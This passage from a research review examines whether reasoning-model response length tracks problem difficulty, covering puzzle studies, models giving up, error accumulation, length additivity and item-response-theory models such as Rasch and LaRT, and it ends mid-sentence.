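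The move count predicted failure only within a single puzzle. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that take about ten. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. They therefore advise against using move counts to compare one puzzle with another. Palod and colleagues also point to familiarity in their maze study, but they use it to explain response length rather than success or failure.

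### Were the models unable or unwilling?

The paper drew quick criticism. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, argues that the study mistook limits on output length for limits on reasoning. Some models had broken off long Tower of Hanoi solutions with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

The token limit itself can't explain most of the failures. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for 8 disks takes about 2,600 tokens and the one for 12 disks about 41,000, both below the 64,000-token limit. Most models failed before 9 disks. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have.

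Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of the paper, and removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The 8-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, but the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that only cut its list short would have made correct moves until it stopped. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a rerun of Tower of Hanoi in which no response reached the 30,000-token cap, which also makes truncation an unlikely cause of the failures.

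Results from both sides imply that the models knew the solution method but had trouble carrying it out. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they wrote a correct one in nearly all of a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt and found that the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the trouble to small random errors that add up. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes 255 moves without a mistake only about 8% of the time. This would explain the fall in accuracy but not the fall in reasoning length.

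In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the required output explains why models fail at the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single response had to be long. The model still failed at around 8 disks, and the tokens it used per request rose with the number of disks and then fell. The length of the required answer can't have caused the fall, because every request asked for the same number of moves. But they ran only ten trials at each size.

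### The impossible crossings

Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had kept the boat at three seats as they added pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible for six pairs or more, and they had counted every response to the impossible puzzles as a failure. The revised paper drops these sizes and points out that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

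That failure didn't recur with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable crossings, and it had little trouble with three pairs and a two-seat boat. It also reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and four seats without using many tokens. Four seats allow a simple repeating solution in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is across after 197 trips. The model did worst, and its responses were longest, with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. Response length was therefore a better indicator of difficulty than puzzle size.

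### How often newer models give up

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested six models on 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, all with solutions that fit within the models' output limits. They distinguished failures in which the model attempted a solution and got it wrong from those in which it abandoned the puzzle and wrote that it lacked the capacity or the room to finish. They call the second kind "context anxiety".

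| Model | Failures in which the model gave up | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 34% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 95% |

The two models with the highest rates of giving up were also two of the main models in Apple's study, which supports Lawsen's view that many of the failures in that study were decisions to stop. Not all reasoning models give up this often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up in far fewer of its failures than its predecessor did.

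A model that gives up on a puzzle might have failed even if it had continued. To test this, Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, on successful reasoning that contained no such complaints. On 7-disk puzzles, which were absent from the fine-tuning data, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%. The model solved two of the thirty puzzles, compared with one before, so its earlier tendency to stop had barely reduced its success at that size. Mostly, its short failures had become long ones, some running to as many as 38,000 tokens.

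Other results show that models can solve larger puzzles than those on which the models Apple tested failed. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible solution to some block-stacking puzzles with more than 100 target blocks, though it failed on about four in ten puzzles in that series.

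### A short answer can mean two things

On puzzles like these, response length rises with the required work, then may fall once the work exceeds what the model can do. Puzzles of very different difficulty can therefore get responses of the same length. For example, a model might write 3,000 tokens on a Tower of Hanoi with 4 disks because it takes only 15 moves, and 3,000 on one with 10 disks because it stops early. Stopping early may also explain why Su and colleagues found that length falls again on questions their models never answered correctly.

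A question is easy for a model if the model's short responses to it are usually right. If they are usually wrong, the model may have given up or made a quick mistake without any sign of trouble. Reading the response sometimes shows which happened, but the test used by Igbinedion and colleagues detects only models that say why they stopped, and some companies hide their models' reasoning.

Responses in which a model gives up aren't always short. Among the wrong responses that Igbinedion and colleagues collected, those that mentioned having too little room were longer on average than the rest. This may be because such responses were more common on larger puzzles, where a model can write a lot before it stops.

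A researcher who knows how many moves a puzzle requires can see that a 3,000-token response to a 1,023-move problem is too short to contain the solution. Most mathematics questions have no known count of required steps, so the length of a moderately long wrong answer can't by itself show whether the question needed little work or far more than the model did.

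## Long problems made of easy steps

How often a model fails on a question depends on how hard each step is, as well as on how many steps there are. Suppose a routine question takes twenty steps of 100 tokens each, and a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time. It completes the 2,000-token solution about 90% of the time, since $0.995^{20} \approx 0.90$. Suppose an insight question takes one step of 200 tokens, but the model finds the necessary trick only half the time. The routine solution is ten times as long, but the model fails on it only about a fifth as often.

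Whether the insight question or the routine question is harder depends on how difficulty is measured. The model has a lower success rate on the insight question, but the routine question takes more steps to solve, even by the shortest solution. The insight question would also be harder by pooled difficulty if most other models miss the trick, but not if they learned it in training. Difficulty for people depends on the measure too, since they might take longer over the routine question and still fail more often on the insight question.

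### How small errors add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps at which a model's success rate falls to $s$, if it gets each step right with probability $p$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, its success rate falls to one half after about 138 steps. A routine question of 13,800 tokens would therefore have the same success rate as the 200-token insight question. For a better model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the number rises to about 693 steps. That improvement might not help with the insight question, so a new model can reverse which of the same two questions is harder.

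The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how reliability changes over a long task. They gave models a list that paired common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning and no recall of facts from training. When they answered without reasoning, nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. If a model were 99% reliable on every turn, its chance of having made no error would take about 69 turns to fall to 50%.

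The models became less reliable as the task went on, partly because of their own mistakes. Planting more errors in the record of earlier turns lowered accuracy at turn 100 further. Earlier errors didn't have this effect on reasoning models, which could also carry out far more steps, with GPT-5 completing more than 2,100 in a single turn.

Models can also be much less reliable on some steps than on others that look alike. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution method for Checker Jumping, one of the puzzles in Apple's study, and asked for each move in a separate request. Each request showed only the current position, so earlier moves couldn't distract the model. The models almost never erred on most moves, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few. Different models mostly had trouble with different moves.

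In one version of the experiment, the model answered each request several times and the software took a vote. GPT-5.2 then solved these shares of the puzzles:

| Checkers of each color | Moves required | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 288 moves but never solved the one with 255. Its moves can't all have been equally reliable, because then the success rate could only fall as the puzzle grew. Voting removes occasional errors, but it can't remove an error the model makes most of the time, and one such error is enough to ruin a solution. A problem that seems to consist of easy steps may therefore contain one that is hard for a particular model.

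### Long but easy problems as training data

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, built problems that are long but not hard. Developers often train reasoning models on difficult problems, and Shen and colleagues suspected that these problems help mainly because their solutions are long. To test this, they compared training sets that had the same number of examples and about the same reasoning length but were meant to differ in difficulty.

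The long problems are of two kinds. For the "composite" problems, a language model was prompted to combine four mathematical ideas from existing questions into either several easy sub-questions or one difficult question. The "double" problems join two unrelated questions. One asks how quickly 48 blacksmiths can shoe 60 horses and then how many of 25,197,624 hot dogs are left over when packed in fours. The difficult single problem printed beside it asks at what angle a falling ladder starts to slip.

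The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on each set and tested them on MATH500 and AIME 2024. The long and difficult sets gave similar results. On AIME, the smaller model scored 13.3% after training on long composites and 10% after training on difficult ones, a difference of one problem out of thirty. The larger model scored 33.3% whether it had trained on double problems or on difficult single ones.

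Shen and colleagues conclude that length matters more than difficulty, but their claim is about what makes good training data, not whether long questions are hard for a trained model. The double problems are more useful than the test scores for answering the second question, because joining two easy questions roughly doubles the required work without adding a harder step. If a model gets each question right 95% of the time, it should get both right about 90% of the time.

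The composites separate length from difficulty less well. The instructions for the supposedly easy ones also asked for a solution path that isn't obvious and a "bottleneck" where the solver has to stop and think, and they warned against problems where "the difficulty is just 'more steps'". The instructions for the difficult composites had the same requirements, so the two sets may have given similar results because they were similarly hard.

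Another experiment used four sets of 300 problems of the same difficulty, with reasoning of about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 87.6% with the shortest examples to nearly 93% with the longest. The longest set also contained eight times as much text as the shortest, which might explain the gain.

The effect on response length is easier to interpret. On MATH500, right answers averaged 4,716 tokens for the model trained on the longest examples and 2,148 for the model trained on the shortest. Wrong answers were also almost twice as long for the model trained on the longest examples. Both models started from the same Qwen model and took the same test, so longer training examples were enough to roughly double response length.

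### More steps or more possibilities

A task can also be demanding because the model has to distinguish many possibilities. Lee and colleagues separated this from the number of steps by describing tasks as simple state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each piece of input moves it to the next state by a fixed rule. Deciding whether 00110 contains an even number of ones takes two states, "even" and "odd", and five steps, one per digit. In another task, soccer players swap positions and the model has to say where one of them ends up. The number of states grows with the number of players, and the number of steps grows with the number of swaps.

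The researchers varied the two numbers across ten tasks. In one task, working out who is lying, the two numbers are always equal, so it can't separate them. The table shows how strongly the best length, the one with the highest accuracy, correlated with each number.

| Model | Trained for long reasoning | Steps | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini | yes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
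| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | yes | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | yes | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 0.60 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | no | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The best response length correlates with the number of steps in every model. It correlates much less with the number of states, at 0.23 on average, though this varies by model. Leaving out R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raises that average to 0.34, and for Qwen2.5-32B the correlation with states is almost as strong as the correlation with steps.

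So for most of these models, a task with more possibilities doesn't need a much longer response, even if it is harder in other ways. Lee and colleagues also found that tasks with similar accuracy can have different best lengths, as the routine and insight questions illustrate.

The researchers only observed a best length and didn't test it by making the models write more or less. Longer responses may be worse because something has already gone wrong in them. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 checks whether a string of brackets balances and keeps recounting the characters, getting 18, 19 and 20 at different points. The recounting makes the response longer without completing any more of the task.

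### Should length be proportional to the work?

Zhang and colleagues go further and propose that in an ideal model, reasoning length $C(x)$ grows in proportion to complexity $\kappa(x)$, the number of elementary steps in the shortest valid solution. They add a second hypothesis, that accuracy $A(x)$ falls exponentially with complexity, as it does in the routine example:

$$C(x) \approx \alpha\,\kappa(x), \qquad A(x) = e^{-\lambda \kappa(x)}$$

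Here $\alpha$ is the number of tokens the model writes per step, and $\lambda$ reflects how often it makes a mistake. If both hypotheses held, two questions with equally long responses would have the same success rate. The routine and insight questions can't both fit this pattern, because the logarithm of the success rate falls by about 0.00005 per token on the routine question and about 0.0035 per token on the insight question, roughly seventy times as fast.

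The main weakness of the proportionality hypothesis is that the shortest solution leaves out the work of finding it. A three-digit lock takes three turns to open for someone who knows the code, but someone who doesn't will need about 500 attempts on average. Similarly, a model that has to find the method for solving a mathematics problem should write much more than the shortest solution, so a departure from proportionality isn't necessarily a fault. The hypothesis is more reasonable when the question supplies the method and the model only has to carry it out.

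Nobody can measure $\kappa$ for most questions, so Zhang and colleagues tested two consequences of proportionality. One is that a model should write more on harder variants of a question. They wrote ten questions in each of four areas (mathematics, science, language and code) and made 30 variants of each, requiring 1 to 30 repetitions of the same operation. For each number of repetitions, they averaged the response length over all 40 questions.

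The study tested ten models in its original version of December 2025 and eleven in the current one, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For ten of the eleven, the rank correlation between average length and the number of repetitions was at least 0.97. For R1-Distill, one of the two models that Su and colleagues compared, the correlation was 0.88. Its responses to the language questions tended to get shorter with more repetitions, and on some code questions it wrote no reasoning.

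The title of The Decoder's news report on the original version, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, contradicts this result. The title does fit the squaring example described earlier, but the article reverses which of the two questions DeepSeek-R1 got right more often.

The high correlations support proportionality less strongly than they appear to. Averaging over 40 questions hides irregular behavior on individual ones, and a rank correlation shows only that length increases with the amount of work, not that it doubles when the work doubles. The test also compares each question only with variants of itself.

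The last point matters for the paper's proof that the two consequences together imply proportionality. The proof treats length as a function $f$ of complexity alone. If joining $m$ independent questions of complexity $u$ multiplies both the complexity and the length by $m$, then $f(mu) = m f(u)$. For any two complexities $u$ and $v$,

$$v\,f(u) = f(uv) = u\,f(v), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{f(u)}{u} = \frac{f(v)}{v}$$

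and the number of tokens per step is always the same. But length can be a function of complexity alone only if a model writes equally much on any two questions of equal complexity, whether they concern geometry or grammar. Comparing variants of the same question doesn't test that.

### Adding two questions together

If response length measures work, it should also be additive, so two independent questions in one prompt should take as many tokens as the two asked separately take combined.

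Zhang and colleagues made 250 pairs of MATH500 questions, each pair drawn from two different subjects, and sampled eight responses to each question and each pair. They divided the average gap between the actual and expected length by the average expected length, so a perfectly additive model would score close to zero. The eleven models scored between 0.32 and 0.53, so the actual length for a pair typically differed from the expected length by about a third to a half. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did two models trained to control their reasoning length.

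Some of the gap is due to chance. If the lengths of a model's responses to the same question typically vary by 40% around their average, even a perfectly additive model would score about 0.11 with eight responses. The actual gaps are three to five times that. Models also usually use fewer tokens for the pair than for the two questions separately. In an extreme case, R1-Distill averaged 2,177 tokens on a question about choosing cookies and 3,547 on one about dividing polynomials, and always got both right. When asked both together, it averaged 732 tokens and its accuracy fell to 25%.

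*ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found the same shortening with two questions that had almost no work in common. Shared work might otherwise explain the shortening, even for questions from different subjects. Adding "1+1=?" after a mathematics problem shortened the reasoning on the original problem by 43% in the 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill and by 49% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Adding a hard question instead shortened it by 49% and 46%, so the difficulty of the added question made little difference. Adding a statement that wasn't a question shortened it by only 15% and 8.5%.

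This also means that researchers can't correct the scale by subtracting a fixed introduction of a few hundred tokens from every response. Joining two questions would save one such introduction, but that can't explain why adding a trivial sum removes almost half the reasoning on another problem. Unless the models spent more than a thousand tokens on 1+1, they wrote less in total on a prompt that required strictly more work. When prompts have different formats, even ranking them by response length can therefore be misleading.

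Models sometimes leave out text that they need. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models several questions per prompt. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed at 96.2% on the easy questions of GSM8K but fell from 81.7% to 52.5% on AIME 2024. A question's success rate, and any label based on it, can thus depend on what else is in the prompt. The size of the effect is less certain. For the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill, Pan and colleagues report almost no loss on GSM8K, while Deng and colleagues report a fall from 90% to 56% with only two questions per prompt. Differences in the prompts or in answer extraction may explain the disagreement.

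Zhang and colleagues trained four models to be more additive, using triplets of correct responses in which the length of the response to the pair was closest to the combined length of the two separate responses. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3 to 5 points, more than it did with randomly chosen correct responses. They take this as support for the idea that better models are more additive. But responses to pairs are usually shorter than this sum, so the selection probably favored longer ones. Shen and colleagues found that training on longer examples can also raise accuracy.

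Without additivity, we can't conclude that a question answered in 6,000 tokens required six times as much work as one answered in 1,000. The ratio also depends on the model's training. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on correct, shortened reasoning from its own answers to prompts with several questions, then tested it on single questions. Its average response length fell from 6,634 to 2,661 tokens on MATH500 and from 21,442 to 14,258 on AIME 2025. Accuracy barely changed on MATH500 and fell from 72.5% to 70.1% on AIME. Judged by length, the AIME problems seemed to need 3.2 times as much reasoning as the MATH500 problems before this training and 5.4 times as much afterward, although the problems were the same.

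## Difficulty estimated from many models

Retraining one model can change how hard two sets of problems seem relative to each other. A difficulty estimate based on many models depends less on any one model's training. Such estimates usually use only whether answers are right or wrong, so researchers can then check how well response length agrees with them.

### The Rasch model

The item response theory formula given earlier, in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, is called the Rasch model. It is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Gjølbye and colleagues fitted this formula to the results of 32 models on three sets of 500 questions: programming problems from Codeforces, mathematics problems from MATH, and logic puzzles that ask whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once.

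On the programming problems, they estimated an ability of 0.64 for R1-32B and −1.89 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without training in long reasoning. The formula turns these numbers into chances of success:

| Difficulty of the question | R1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 29% |
| 0 | 65% | 13% |
| 1 | 41% | 5% |

The percentages depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the percentages unchanged. A difficulty of 0 therefore has no meaning outside the set of models and questions that produced it.

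In every row, R1-32B's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are about 12.6 times those of the other model. This follows from the Rasch model's main assumption, that the stronger of two models has better odds on every question by the same factor. If that were exactly true, a weaker model could never have a real advantage on any question, and R1-Distill's advantage sets over DeepScaleR would be due entirely to luck. Even if the assumption is false, the Rasch model gives each question a single difficulty, which averages over real differences between the models.

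A common extension lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones:

$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ solves question } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

The new number, $a_i$, is the question's discrimination. Adding it hardly changed the difficulty rankings in the data of Gjølbye and colleagues. The rankings with and without it correlated at 0.99 for programming, 0.97 for mathematics and 0.94 for logic.

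Discrimination matters more when it is close to zero. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, estimated it for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It averaged 1.93 for high school government and politics but only 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had zero discrimination. On those 121 questions, models with higher estimated ability did no better than the rest, so success does not become likely at any level of ability, and an estimated difficulty means very little. The models had to answer without written reasoning, which may be why the mathematics questions distinguished between them so poorly.

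### What a pool of models corrects

When two models' labels define the sets, a lucky batch of ten answers can move a question from one set to another. In a pool of 32 models, each model supplies only a small part of the evidence about a question. When Gjølbye and colleagues re-estimated the difficulties with one model removed at a time, each new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the original. With a pool, researchers can also leave out the models being compared, and they don't need cutoffs between labels.

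The estimates also agree to some extent with measures from outside the pool. They correlate moderately with Codeforces ratings and MATH levels, as mentioned earlier, and at 0.56 with the number of conditions in the logic puzzles. Codeforces ratings come from human contestants, so a habit shared by the models couldn't have produced them, and pooled difficulty must partly reflect the questions themselves.

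The difficulty estimate still depends on which models are in the pool. All 32 models failed every attempt at 43 of the programming problems and 30 of the mathematics problems. The results cannot determine how far these problems are beyond the models' ability, so Gjølbye and colleagues assigned them difficulties by convention. Stronger models might solve some of them fairly easily. The paper therefore calls its measure "model-pooled difficulty".

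The estimates also depend on the testing conditions. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest estimated ability of all 32 models in programming and logic, but in mathematics it ranks below the 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill. The most likely reason is a problem with its output, such as a missing answer or one in an unexpected format, rather than a weakness in mathematics. The fitting procedure doesn't distinguish between the two, so it counts these failures as evidence that the problems are hard.

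### Related models and wrong answer keys

A pool of 32 models may provide far fewer than 32 independent measurements of difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu point out that running the same model again reduces the noise in its results but doesn't add another independent model. In their simulations, the error in the estimated difficulties shrank with the square root of the number of independent models, so halving the error takes four times as many. Models from the same family are not fully independent either. On the government and politics questions, models derived from Mistral formed a visible group, with a different pattern of strengths from other models of similar ability.

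Ten of the 32 models in the study by Gjølbye and colleagues are Qwen models or their descendants. Removing one of them leaves nine with similar training, so the high correlations after removing single models don't rule out a family's influence on the difficulty scale. Removing a whole family at a time would be a better test.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or above. This removes near-copies, but the most similar remaining pair still had a correlation of 0.78.

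Land and Bikel mainly study wrong answer keys, another source of error that pooling models doesn't remove. If the key is wrong, good models fail together, and the question looks very hard. To detect this, Land and Bikel gave each question a ceiling, the chance that an extremely able model would give the listed answer, and checked whether a ceiling of one or zero fitted the results better. Zero fits better when stronger models are *less* likely to give the listed answer, a pattern that difficulty can't explain. They ranked nearly 20,000 questions this way, and 95% of the top 200 had wrong answer keys, leaving aside questions with no single best answer. GPT-5.4 checked the keys by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so it could share some of the pool's mistakes.

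### Removing the effect of length

Researchers can use difficulty scores to study what else changes as questions get harder. Response length complicates this, because much of what changes with difficulty also changes with length. Gjølbye and colleagues asked whether models process hard problems differently or just for longer.

A model's internal activations change with each token it writes. The activations at each token form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space, so a response traces a path. The "directness" of the path is the straight-line distance between its ends divided by the distance traveled. It is 1 for a straight line and close to 0 for a path that keeps doubling back.

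Longer paths are usually less direct, even when the way of moving stays the same. A person who takes 100 steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, a directness of 0.1. After 400 random steps, the distance is about 20 steps and the directness is 0.05. Models write more on harder problems, so length alone should make their paths less direct on those problems. Across six reasoning models, the median correlation between directness and difficulty on the programming problems was −0.73.

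To correct for this, Gjølbye and colleagues estimated how direct each model's paths usually are at a given length and subtracted that from the measured directness. The difference shows whether a path was more or less direct than is normal for its length. The correction reversed the sign of the correlation with difficulty, giving a median of +0.41. For models without reasoning training, the corrected median was −0.04.

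The other domains gave weaker results. On MATH, the corrected correlation for reasoning models was only +0.05. On the logic puzzles it was +0.26, but it was almost the same for the ordinary models, at +0.24.

A similar reversal could occur in any study that compares easy and hard questions. If a quantity depends on response length, it will also seem to depend on difficulty, and the apparent effect can have the wrong sign. Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without the correction.

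Correcting for length can also remove some of the effect of difficulty itself. If harder problems cause longer responses, difficulty affects a model partly through length. A researcher who corrects for length before measuring how much more computing a model uses on hard problems will find a difference close to zero, because the extra computing consists almost entirely of extra tokens.

Comparing responses of equal length also selects unusual cases. A model that writes 10,000 tokens on an easy problem has probably wandered, whereas a hard problem may need that many. Wandering on easy problems might therefore partly explain why the paths on hard ones are more direct.

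The results also depend on the formula used to correct for length. Gjølbye and colleagues tried four. The gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones on the programming problems remained under all four, but its size varied. For individual models, two of the formulas gave nearly the same results. A third gave results unrelated to the main formula's, and the fourth gave results that correlated negatively with the main formula's (−0.62).

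### A joint model of success and length

Researchers can model length alongside success instead of removing it. Psychologists have long done this with the time people spend on test questions. Van der Linden proposed the best-known method in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, a 2005 report for the Law School Admission Council, with a journal version in 2007. It gives each person an ability and a speed, and each question a difficulty and a typical time.

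Latency-Response Theory (LaRT), first published in December 2025 and later revised, applies the same idea to language models, with reasoning tokens in place of time. For question $i$ and model $j$,

$$\Pr(R_{ij} = 1) = \Phi\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big), \qquad \log T_{ij} = \omega_i - \varphi_i \tau_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

In the first equation, $R_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer is right, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S shape as the curve in the Rasch model. The symbols for ability, difficulty and discrimination are the same as before.

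In the second equation, $T_{ij}$ is the number of tokens before the final answer. The question's length tendency is $\omega_i$, the model's speed is $\tau_j$, and $\varphi_i$ sets how strongly speed affects length on that question. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is random variation. With $\omega_i = 8$ and $\varphi_i = 0.5$, a model of average speed typically writes $e^8$, or about 2,980, tokens. A model one standard deviation slower typically writes about 4,910, and a model one standard deviation faster about 1,810.

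Ability and speed each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models, and their correlation is $\rho$. This correlation is the only link between the two equations.

Because LaRT estimates difficulty and length tendency separately, it can describe a routine question that draws long responses (low $b_i$, high $\omega_i$) and a question that needs an insight but draws short ones (high $b_i$, low $\omega_i$). However, $\omega_i$ measures how much the models in the pool write on a question, which may differ from how much the question requires. If all the models habitually recheck their work on a certain kind of question, the rechecking will raise $\omega_i$ for those questions.

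### Abler models write more

LaRT's developers applied it to the results of 138 models on MATH500 and three competition sets, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They found a strongly negative correlation between ability and speed on all four, meaning that more able models wrote more. The correlation was stronger on the harder sets. People show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Generalized Latent Variable Models for Location, Scale, and Shape parameters* reports a correlation of 0.28 between ability and time taken in data from PISA 2018, an international school test.

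The developers report 138 models, but the published list has just over 80 names. They seem to have counted many models twice, once for each of the two prompts they used. The pool mixes models trained for long reasoning, such as QwQ-32B, with much weaker ones that write little, including GPT-2 from 2019. Much of the correlation may come from the contrast between these two groups.

The developers capped reasoning at 10,240 tokens, which they considered generous because the human-written solutions in MATH rarely exceed 1,000. The cap was tight for some models in the pool. R1-32B averaged more than 13,000 tokens on all but the easiest third of the contest problems when Hassid and colleagues allowed it 32,768. According to *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?*, van der Linden's method tends to suit tests with generous time limits or none. A tight cap lowers both the length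 and the score of the models that write the most. This would tend to hide the link between ability and length, so the cap probably didn't create that link.

The questions' length tendencies were higher on the harder sets, except for AIME 2025, the hardest. The developers suggest that its problems were too hard for most of the models in the pool, which were fairly small, and that some models gave short wrong answers without proper reasoning. Responses were also shorter on the hardest questions in the study by Su and colleagues and in the puzzle experiments.

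### Why this fits with shorter right answers

The finding that stronger models write more is compatible with the repeated-answer experiments, where correct answers were shorter, because those experiments compare one model's attempts at the same question. Both patterns appear in the data of Hassid and colleagues, where R1-670B did better with its shorter answers but still wrote more than the weaker LN-Super-49B.

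In LaRT, R1-670B would have a higher ability $\theta_j$ and a lower speed $\tau_j$ than LN-Super-49B. The random term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ would account for all the differences in length between R1-670B's attempts at the same question. LaRT assumes that this term is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The assumption comes from van der Linden's method, in which success and time are independent once a person's ability and speed are known, as *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy* explains.

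The repeated-answer experiments show that the assumption is false for reasoning models. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) notes that time and accuracy can remain associated in models of this type, which then need a separate term for the association. LaRT has no such term, so it can't reproduce the repeated-answer finding.

### How much of the length belongs to the model

If length were mostly a property of the question, different models would write similar amounts on the same questions. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, compared models on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. The current version covers models that were available in spring 2026. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, where "A17B" means that the model uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token:

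| Model | Accuracy | Tokens, all questions | Tokens, science | Tokens, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | 116,222 | 37,287 | 200,282 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 46.0% | 43,364 | 13,878 | 72,916 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 53.5% | 23,554 | 14,045 | 33,166 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 67.5% | 26,178 | 12,355 | 35,771 |

The smallest model wrote 4.4 times as much as the largest and answered less than a third as many questions correctly. Here the more capable models mostly wrote less, the opposite of the pattern in LaRT's pool. Across all 37 models and settings in OckBench, the rank correlation between accuracy and average length is only about 0.13, so the link between ability and length depends heavily on which models are compared.

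Some of the smallest model's output may be repetition, which would still be a property of the model rather than the question. The model averaged 200,282 tokens on mathematics and got 9% right, and Du and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0 where they could, which can make models loop.

A single model can vary even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave these results on the same 200 questions at different effort settings:

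| Effort setting | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.0% | 260 |
| low | 75.0% | 1,603 |
| medium | 86.0% | 4,692 |
| high | 88.5% | 10,018 |
| xhigh | 90.0% | 13,271 |

The highest setting used 51 times as many tokens as the lowest. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the first 1,343 additional tokens. Going from medium to xhigh nearly tripled the response length and raised accuracy by four percentage points.

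Models can also reach nearly the same accuracy with very different amounts of text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 82.5% right with 83,585 tokens on average, and GPT-5.4 at medium effort got 82.0% right with 3,177. Tokenizer differences explain little of this gap in length, because token counts differed by at most 10% when Du and colleagues ran several tokenizers on the same text.

The way Du and colleagues chose their questions exaggerates the differences between models. They kept questions that between 10% and 90% of their initial group of models got right, then picked those where the models' token counts varied most. They reason that high variation means a question has several valid routes to the answer, but it could also mean that some models get stuck. Either way, the gap between models would probably be smaller on questions chosen at random.

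Within a model, response length still gave some indication of question difficulty. At the nine OpenAI settings with reasoning, responses generally used more tokens on questions that fewer models solved. But Gemini 3 Pro used about 20,000 tokens on nearly every question, so its response length is a much weaker indicator of difficulty than GPT-5.5's.

### Does adding length improve the estimates?

LaRT uses length to estimate ability, so a model can move up the ranking by writing more. Before it takes any graded answers into account, its best guess of a model's ability is

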